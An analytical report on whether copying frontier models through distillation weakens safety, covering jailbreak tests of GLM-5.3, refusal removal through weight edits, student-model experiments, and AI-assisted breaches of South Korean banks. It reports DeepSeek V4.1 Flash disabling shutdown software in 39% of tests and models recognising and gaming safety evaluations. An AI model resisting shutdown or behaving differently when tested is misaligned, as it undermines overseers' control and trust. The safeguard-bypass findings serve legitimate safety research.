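Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after delaying it by two weeks for more safety testing. CAISI assessed its cyber capabilities in September, and two other organisations tested whether it would refuse.

Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In a separate assessment by the same firm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, so it did not refuse those nine. OpenAI's model presumably had some of its safeguards off, as is usual in capability tests. Because GPT-6 Astra also complied, GLM-5.3's lack of refusals does not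 show that it is a copy.

The other test came from Anthropic, which had earlier that month accused Zhipu of copying Claude. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". They conclude that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

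Anthropic's own data include a result that fits poorly with the idea that a copied model comes without refusals. As released, and without any attempt to trick it, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The model does have refusal training, but the training doesn't hold up against someone who is trying to get past it, which matters a great deal for safety because serious attackers will try.

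Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals, and the model then refused only 6% of requests. Outsiders cannot alter Claude in this way. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a joint report published in late 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP. CAISI tested only models with their refusals intact, and it warned that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. The warning applies equally to gpt-oss and Llama.

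### Chinese tests and disclosures

Independent safety tests by Chinese groups are rare. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API. Fangcun said it received no money or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 versions on several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in 39% of tests, it disabled software that was about to shut it down. That rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

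Fangcun mainly tested whether the model stays within its instructions and under human control, so its results cannot be compared with CAISI's figures on malicious requests. They do suggest that DeepSeek, or a developer whose models' outputs it trained on, has been improving this kind of behaviour.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models hardly ever used to do this but now do it nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may go along with a dangerous request because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. The tests could therefore understate or overstate the risk.

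The companies publish few safety results. CAISI notes, for example, that Zhipu published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no comparable American figure, and the 857 models probably include many minor variants, so the 3.6% may look worse than it is. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders cannot credit them with unpublished results.

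### Does more copying go with weaker safeguards?

The available figures do not show that the heaviest copiers have the models with the weakest safeguards, as one would expect if copying were the main cause. DeepSeek's models have the worst results, from R1 in early 2025 to V4 Pro in 2026, yet the company accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure. Its much larger collection from Claude came in July 2026, after it had released all of those models. Alibaba is by far the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's counts. CAISI has tested one of its Qwen models for censorship, but no CAISI test of how a Qwen model handles malicious requests has come to light.

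This is also weak evidence against the theory. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI. Zhipu's figure covers 17 days in June and July, so at least some of those exchanges came too late for GLM-5.2. Only three of the accused companies have safeguard results, so any pattern could be due to chance.

Testing an American model distilled from a rival's would separate the effect of distillation from anything specific to Chinese developers. Grok is the obvious candidate because xAI reportedly trained it on OpenAI's outputs, but CAISI's safeguard comparisons don't include it.

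### The three claims

These tests mainly support the claim that the second developer fails to add safeguards of its own, which is one of the three claims behind the worry about distillation. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others.

The tests cannot show that a model got its abilities from another model, because a finished model's score is the same whether the ability came from Claude's answers, reinforcement learning or better engineering.

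These tests also do not show whether a teacher model's refusals carry over to the student. A finished model reflects both what its developer copied and any safety training the developer did afterwards, so a bad score means the two together were not enough. To find out what the copying contributed, researchers have to train a student themselves and measure its refusals before and after distillation.

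The tests are more informative about what each company did before release. DeepSeek repeatedly released models that were vulnerable to jailbreaks, while gpt-oss probably shows that an open-weight developer could have done much better. Zhipu added refusals, or at least kept them, but they fail when the attacker is persistent or the task looks routine. Moonshot seems to have done less than Zhipu. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 more cautious on biology questions than the other Chinese models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and Kimi K3 attempted attacks when testers asked it to.

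Chinese developers' conduct may already be changing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were releasing models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, after the Chinese government proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Unlike refusal training, reducing an ability still limits misuse of an open-weight model after someone strips out its refusals, because the model remains bad at writing exploits. They would have to train the skill back in, perhaps on another model's answers.

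## Experiments on which safety behaviour a student takes over

Several groups have trained small open-weight students to see how copying a teacher alone affects a model's safety behaviour. Some students became more cautious and others became less cautious. In one experiment, the outcome depended on which of the teacher's refusals the researchers kept.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, the makers of several small open models claimed that training on ChatGPT's answers had made the models nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. They took the conversations from public collections, mainly a website where users shared their chats, and sent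 no requests to OpenAI.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, the largest student's score fell from 20% to 15% after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The students had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. For example, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student with the most data 81%. Copying a single skill worked better. Training the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the factual test raised its score from 20% to 27%. The OpenThoughts students of 2025 made large gains from reasoning traces, so the paper's general pessimism about copying ability is out of date.

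The researchers also measured the toxicity of the students' responses to a standard set of prompts. The responses became less toxic as the students trained on more of ChatGPT's text, because the students learned to decline much as ChatGPT does. This counts against the claim that distillation always loses the teacher's safety behaviour.

The conditions favoured this result, though. LLaMA had no refusal training to lose, and the shared chats covered whatever users had asked. The researchers removed duplicates and text in other languages, but they don't report removing refusals. They also used an automatic scorer that rates tone, so polite instructions for making a nerve agent would probably pass.

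*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models and found that which group did better depended on the measure. On harmless prompts, toxicity was only slightly higher in the students, at 20% compared with 18%, but the rate of stereotyped answers was 10.5% compared with 4.9%. On one privacy attack, the students leaked private information 50% of the time and the ordinary models 97%.

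### Harmless medical answers

The result most often cited for the opposite view comes from Jahan and Sun's *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025). They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to a medical model, Meditron-7B, and used 25,000 of its answers to fine-tune Llama 3 8B. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The questions were ordinary medical ones, so the student had no examples of how to refuse a dangerous request.

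The student, its teacher and the Llama model the student was trained from then received 50 harmful medical prompts, such as requests for a forged prescription. An automatic classifier judged 86% of the student's answers unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the base model's. On a set of 5,000 machine-written prompts, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%. The larger set is the better guide, and on it the student's unsafe rate was 17 points above the base model's, rather than 40.

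Jahan and Sun estimate the cost at about $12. They mention both 16 hours on one graphics processor and 27.8 million tokens of queries, and it isn't clear whether the $12 covers both. A frontier model would cost more to query. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the same volume would cost about $420, which any company could afford.

The study is weaker evidence about lost safeguards than its headline suggests, because the teacher, Meditron, had few safeguards to pass on. On the larger set, it gave unsafe answers about as often as the untrained Llama. Jahan and Sun also counted how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of declining. Meditron was much more cautious by that measure, giving a substantive answer 14% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained Llama and 94% for the student. But if Meditron declined 86% of the 50 prompts and 66% of its responses were unsafe, at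 least half of its responses were both refusals and unsafe, so at least one of the two measures must be unreliable.

It is also doubtful that the student was a good copy of its teacher, Meditron. After training, its answers were less similar to Meditron's on one measure (down from 0.50 to 0.42) and slightly more similar on another (up from 0.32 to 0.35). In their discussion, Jahan and Sun cite a similarity of 0.54 between the student and the teacher, but in their table that figure is the similarity between the student and its base model. They report no scores on medical exams, so they have not shown that the student gained the teacher's ability.

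The experiment also lacks a control. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken refusals no matter who wrote the text, so the researchers needed a second student trained on text from another source, such as answers by human doctors. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents, includes such controls to separate the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports a loss of safety across several model families, along with better task performance. The prompt template, the fixed text around each request in training, made the loss worse. A rival could therefore weaken its student's refusals through a formatting choice, without deleting anything.

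### Which refusals stay in the data

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested whether training a student on refusals is enough to make it safe, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers sent o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and used its replies to fine-tune three students that already had refusal training. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts.

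| Student | Unsafe answers before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on the safer teacher's replies made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Llama's small rise could be chance.

The researchers think one reason is the kind of reply o1-mini gave. Another model classed 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully or handled a risky role-play without revealing anything dangerous. A small student may learn to engage with such prompts without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. Gemma was still less safe than at the start, but by a smaller margin.

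The type of refusal mattered in this experiment, which is the closest published test of how keeping or deleting refusals affects a student. However, removing the boundary cases also made the dataset smaller. The researchers did not train a student on an equally small random sample, so part of the improvement could come from less training. They also did not test the case most like a rival's, which is deleting the refusals and keeping everything else.

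Other work shows that a teacher can improve a student's safety if the training is designed for that purpose. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a student with seven billion parameters on written analyses of dangerous requests. The student resisted attacks much better when a large DeepSeek or Qwen model had written the analyses than when it had written its own. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a student's safety varied with the choice of teacher but did not simply increase with the teacher's size or ability.

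Training on safety data can also make the student less capable. *ThinkSafe* trained two small models, each on safety data that the other had written. One model's rate of unsafe answers fell by 14.3 points, but the other lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests. All three students of o1-mini also lost about 5 to 8 points in mathematics. A company that copies a model for its reasoning therefore has a reason to leave the refusals out, even if it doesn't want to build a dangerous model.

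Some safety behaviour may be impossible to copy through an API. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) studied a teacher whose developers had built safety in from the earliest stage of training. The student took over that safety only when the teacher supervised the student's own attempts. This method uses the teacher's token probabilities, which a rival querying a closed model doesn't get.

### What harmless answers carry

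A student can learn something about a behaviour that never appears in the data, although the loss formula for fine-tuning suggests otherwise. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, none of which contained a refusal or a harmful request, and trained three smaller models on them. One was an older Qwen model, and the other two came from different model families.

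The students took on their teacher's attitude to risk. In a test where a model acting as a manager must choose between its goal and people's safety, one student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the reckless one. For a second student, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect came partly from word choices that a reader would not notice. At about 2% of positions in the text, the two teachers would have chosen different next words. When the researchers excluded those positions from training, the gap shrank from 28 points to 20 for the first student and from 23 to 10 for the second. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers. It was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student hardly showed it.

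Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students on tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. The two teachers complied at similar rates, 5.5% and 5.0% on one of the tests, so there was almost no difference for the students to inherit. The result is therefore weak evidence that attitudes transfer through harmless answers and refusals don't. Comparing a student with its own teacher is more informative. The unaltered Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of requests on that test, while one of its students complied with 21%, so that student evidently did not pick up its teacher's refusals from science answers.

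*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) supports the distinction more directly. The researchers trained teachers to refuse whenever a request contained a hidden trigger, and the teachers did so almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, although they took on broader traits. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities inherited more of it. Ordinary refusals also depend on a condition, that the request is dangerous, so they may be similarly hard to learn from text that rarely includes dangerous requests. The comparison is imperfect, because a hidden trigger is arbitrary, while danger is a broad idea that a student may already partly understand.

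Students can also pick up unsafe behaviour from filtered data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of an unsafe agent behaved unsafely 20 percentage points more often than a control group trained on data in the same format, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. A rival that copies a cautious teacher may acquire some of its caution in the same way, but nobody has measured this for a commercial frontier model.

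Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model can also make it more capable of harmful tasks. Refusals and most misuse filters judge one request or answer at a time, so they can all work as designed and still not prevent this transfer if each answer is harmless on its own. The developer would have to notice the pattern across many requests, or who is sending them. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose September report made a similar claim without publishing the evidence.

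### From small students to large laboratories

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the students' starting points. LLaMA in 2023 had no refusals, so copying ChatGPT's made it safer. The students of o1-mini already refused most harmful requests, and further training disrupted that behaviour. On this account, a company that starts from a base model without safety training and keeps the teacher's plain refusals should get a somewhat safer model, while one that starts from a safety-trained model and copies only code should get a less safe one.

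An experiment could test how removing a teacher's refusals from the training data affects a student's safety behaviour. Researchers would collect a broad set of one teacher's answers, including its refusals, and train copies of the same student on the full set, on the set without refusals, and on the set without an equal number of random harmless answers. They would repeat this with a base model and a safety-trained model as the student, and measure each copy's ability and how often it complies with harmful requests. No published study appears to have done all of this.

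Even a clean result would come from models much smaller than the ones in dispute. Most of the students described here had 1 to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Many of the experiments used LoRA and tens of thousands of examples, whereas some companies collected tens of millions of exchanges, by Anthropic's count. Larger students of o1-mini, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. That range is too wide to predict the effect on a model fifty times the size.

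A large laboratory also keeps training its model after distillation, and that later training can outweigh what the model copied. Tang and Yen gave their students further safety training in two ways. Fine-tuning on safety data raised one student's compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 60%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to 7%, with no loss on the science questions. A company can therefore probably make its copied model refuse plain harmful requests. After the same treatment, however, a student of the reckless teacher still took more risks with people's safety than a student of the ordinary one.

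## Two withheld or restricted models and the open models that followed

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell freely can withhold it or restrict its use. Either choice protects people only until a competitor releases a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and in June it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking. Within months, Zhipu and Moonshot, both of which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, released the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

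### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The company gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview covered two skills, finding software flaws and building exploits for them. The improvement in exploit building was especially large. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to build working exploits for flaws that Mozilla has since patched in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The public benchmarks of the time were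 too easy to measure exploit building properly, so Anthropic later worked with the makers of two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months and a week after Mythos Preview, and published its weights about two weeks later. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. It produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had accused it of copying, so it had an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous.

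CAISI's assessment of 17 September supports part of Anthropic's finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because Mythos Preview was four months old when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. According to Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour run of ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. In Irregular's longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios even once. Zhipu had roughly caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April, at least at building exploits, but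 was still behind Mythos 5.

Anthropic's main safeguard for Mythos Preview was control over who could use it. In the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, the Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That was a benefit of the delay, though the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed after they were found. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known, unpatched flaws in widely used software.

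Zhipu also took precautions with GLM-5.3, giving early access only to selected partners. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

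*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these guardrails as temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. Once Zhipu published the weights, its screening and monitoring applied only to people who used its own service. The model's refusal training still applied to everyone else, but Anthropic found it easy to bypass.

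### Where GLM-5.3's ability came from

None of the reported copying campaigns involved Mythos Preview. If Zhipu copied its way to Mythos Preview's level, it did so from other models.

One candidate is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens of its output, along with output from Claude Opus models. GPT-5.5 would have been a good source of hacking skills. The UK's AISI says that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. So while Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI was selling a model with some of the same skills, although GPT-5.5's filters would have blocked many requests for exploits.

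The timing also fits copying. Zhipu wrote that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to *GLM-5.3* (2026) on the company blog noze. Post-training is everything a developer does after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on another model's answers. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, only two months before GLM-5.3, and Anthropic recorded Zhipu's use of Claude during those two months. Anthropic also says that Zhipu looked for American models' solutions to hacking exercises before it released GLM-5.3.

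However, Zhipu could have made much of this progress without distilling another model. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks. Building exploits is as well suited to reinforcement learning as mathematics is, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

GLM-5.3's scores suggest that practice through reinforcement learning mattered. In CAISI's tests of models without their filters, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, while Zhipu reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Zhipu ran its own test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits than the models it allegedly copied, imitation can't fully explain its ability. Zhipu may have started with copied solutions and made most of the remaining gains through reinforcement learning, which is the pattern Lambert describes for distillation generally. No published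 evidence shows how much each contributed.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic's system card of 9 June 2026 covers two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for ordinary customers and has safeguards against hacking. Anthropic provides Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to vetted users. A rival that trained on Fable 5's answers would therefore be learning from the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but only from the answers that the safeguards let through.

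Later in June, the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The suspension raised doubts about whether foreign businesses could rely on American AI, just as Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.2 with open weights.

Blocking foreigners would have added little protection against Moonshot. Its staff were already barred from using Claude and, by Anthropic's account, gained access through false identities and resellers. A worldwide suspension blocks disguised customers along with all the honest ones, but only while it lasts.

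The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". This is a much more direct claim than any about GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, because it names both the teacher and the student. But the agencies did not publish how many exchanges there were, when they took place or what Moonshot asked for. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude from May to July, but that period began before Fable 5 was released, so some of the exchanges must have been with other Claude models.

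The dates make it hard to see how Fable 5 could have contributed much to Kimi K3. The agencies' advisory of 8 September already discusses K3, so at most three months passed between Fable 5's system card and Moonshot's finished model, and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for part of that time. Lambert doubts the claim for this reason. Moonshot could still have added fine-tuning data from Fable 5 in the last weeks of training to improve particular skills, but it must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable 5 existed.

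Kimi K3 is a strong open-weight model, but it is far behind Fable 5's unrestricted version at hacking. CAISI measured K3's ExploitBench score at 32%, above GLM-5.2's 21%. ExploitBench gives credit for each milestone on the way to a complete exploit, so a model can score 32% without finishing one. In the joint American and British test, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. Arbitrary code execution means making the target run any program the attacker chooses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

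So whatever Moonshot took from Fable 5, it did not get the skill that Anthropic had restricted. Fable 5's safeguards may be part of the reason, since by Anthropic's account they led Zhipu to give up on copying Fable 5's hacking solutions. But Moonshot may not have asked for exploits, or may have used very little of Fable 5's output. Moonshot's own safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting the attacks, but K3 was not good enough to complete them.

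### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding an earlier closed model with scores similar to the open-weight model's and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from an earlier six to ten. The estimate is a range because the lag varied by kind of test. CAISI (2026) found a similar lag for GLM-5.2.

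| Comparison by | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Other cyber tests | 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Cyber capabilities | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Overall capabilities | 6 |
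| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Building exploits | 4 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in general capability at about four months.

These estimates are less precise than they look. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so one new model can change the estimate by months. In the spring of 2026, no open-weight model came near Mythos Preview at building exploits, so all anyone could say about the lag then was that it was still growing. The estimates also count from the closed model's announcement or release. The lag would be longer if counted from the day the capability first existed in a laboratory, because the developer must have had the model for some time before making it public.

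The lag and the test scores behind it don't show how much copying contributed. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell while Chinese developers were copying heavily, according to the agencies, but those developers were also improving their own methods.

The length of the lag matters to defenders whether or not copying caused it. UK AISI treats it as the time people with access to the best closed systems have to act before similar hacking skills become available without the same safeguards. A bank that takes six months to patch its software would therefore benefit little from a four-month head start.

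### Removing safeguards from published weights

Refusal training changes the same weights that store everything else a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can train them further to undo the refusals. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, because the model already has the dangerous skill and only the refusals have to change.

A company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can inspect their training data and stop the fine-tuning, but it can't do either with a model that people have downloaded. CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent the model's safeguards.

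In the foreword to their report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP estimate that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs "a few thousand dollars in compute". They name no source, but the estimate comes just after their summary of Anthropic's and NIST's findings on the model. It may have come from Anthropic's own experiment, which removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals. The figure is plausible in any case, because the change requires so little training.

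That cost is even less of an obstacle than it appears, because only one person has to pay it and can then post the altered weights for everyone else. Many attackers would not need altered weights, given how easily Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards without them. Running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes expensive hardware, so a small-time criminal is more likely to rent access to one than to download and run one.

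### The South Korean bank breaches

In their foreword, the House committees call a series of breaches at South Korean banks an "early warning" of what Chinese open-weight models make possible. From late September to early October 2026, someone stole customer data from seven financial firms, including three of the country's largest banks. The breaches exposed information about more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers. The stolen data included names, annual incomes and loan limits, but the head of the Financial Services Commission said there was no sign that it could be used directly to make payments.

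CrowdStrike, an American security firm, published the most detailed evidence about the attacker's tools on 7 October. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes how the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that directs AI models to search a system for weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

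The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* explains that CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence because the attacker had left configuration files and session histories in folders that anyone could open. The files also showed that the attacker had asked an AI model where criminals sell Korean data. Press reports say the attacker asked Claude, but Claude Code can evidently run on other companies' models, so another model may have answered.

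CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but it did not name anyone. The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group* reports that Logpresso, a Korean firm, later connected a Telegram account from the files to a Chinese group that sells attacks on websites, but said the connection does not prove who broke into the banks. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* notes that the Korean authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks before CrowdStrike published its report. President Lee Jae Myung said, however, that there were signs of it in some of them.

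AI probably made the attacks faster. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. But the methods don't seem to have required anything like the skill of Mythos Preview, which can write new browser exploits. The attacker targeted less protected systems used by loan brokers and employees instead of the banks' core networks, and probably tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches.

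The case also doesn't show what happens when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. The attacker probably used DeepSeek's model through a reseller of API access, which doesn't require downloading or altering the weights. ARTEX is also open source. After learning of the misuse, its developer stopped updating it and said it would become closed source, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

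It is even less clear that distillation made a difference. Anthropic says DeepSeek collected text from Claude in July, and some of that text may have gone into V4.1-Flash. Nobody has shown that it did, or that it improved the skills the attacker used. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The attacker may have preferred DeepSeek because it refused less, or because it was cheap and easy to get. Grok 4.6 also played a role in the operation, which suggests that having to use an American developer's model would not have stopped the attacker.

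Researchers could test whether copying mattered by running ARTEX against a replica of one of the breached systems, first with V4.1-Flash and then with safeguarded versions of Claude and GPT. If Claude and GPT refused, that would show the value of their safeguards, but not that DeepSeek needed Claude's answers to build a model capable of the attack.

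## Technical defences and what they cost

American developers already try to prevent copying, although they don't yet know how much it contributes to attacks like those on the South Korean banks. They check who their customers are, look for accounts that work together, hide their models' reasoning and sometimes change the answers that suspected copiers receive. All of these measures also affect customers who have never copied anything.

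### Identity checks and linked accounts

By February 2026, Anthropic had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because copiers most often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders must therefore pass stricter checks before they can use Claude.

Checks on customers do less to stop a determined copier. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells American AI services to people in China. Its suppliers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and accept Chinese payment methods. They forge identity documents when a developer asks for them. If that fails, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person.

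Most kinds of customer in this resale market, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, have nothing to do with distillation. They pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits and sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's replies to companies that train models. A Chinese developer can therefore train on Claude's answers without opening an account. Uren expects any restriction short of a complete ban to have a limited effect.

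Developers also look for suspicious patterns among the accounts they have already accepted. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning looks ordinary on its own, but is suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the US agencies' advisory lists further signs, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

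An ordinary business whose software runs overnight would show some of the same signs as a copier. Copiers also hide among ordinary customers. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

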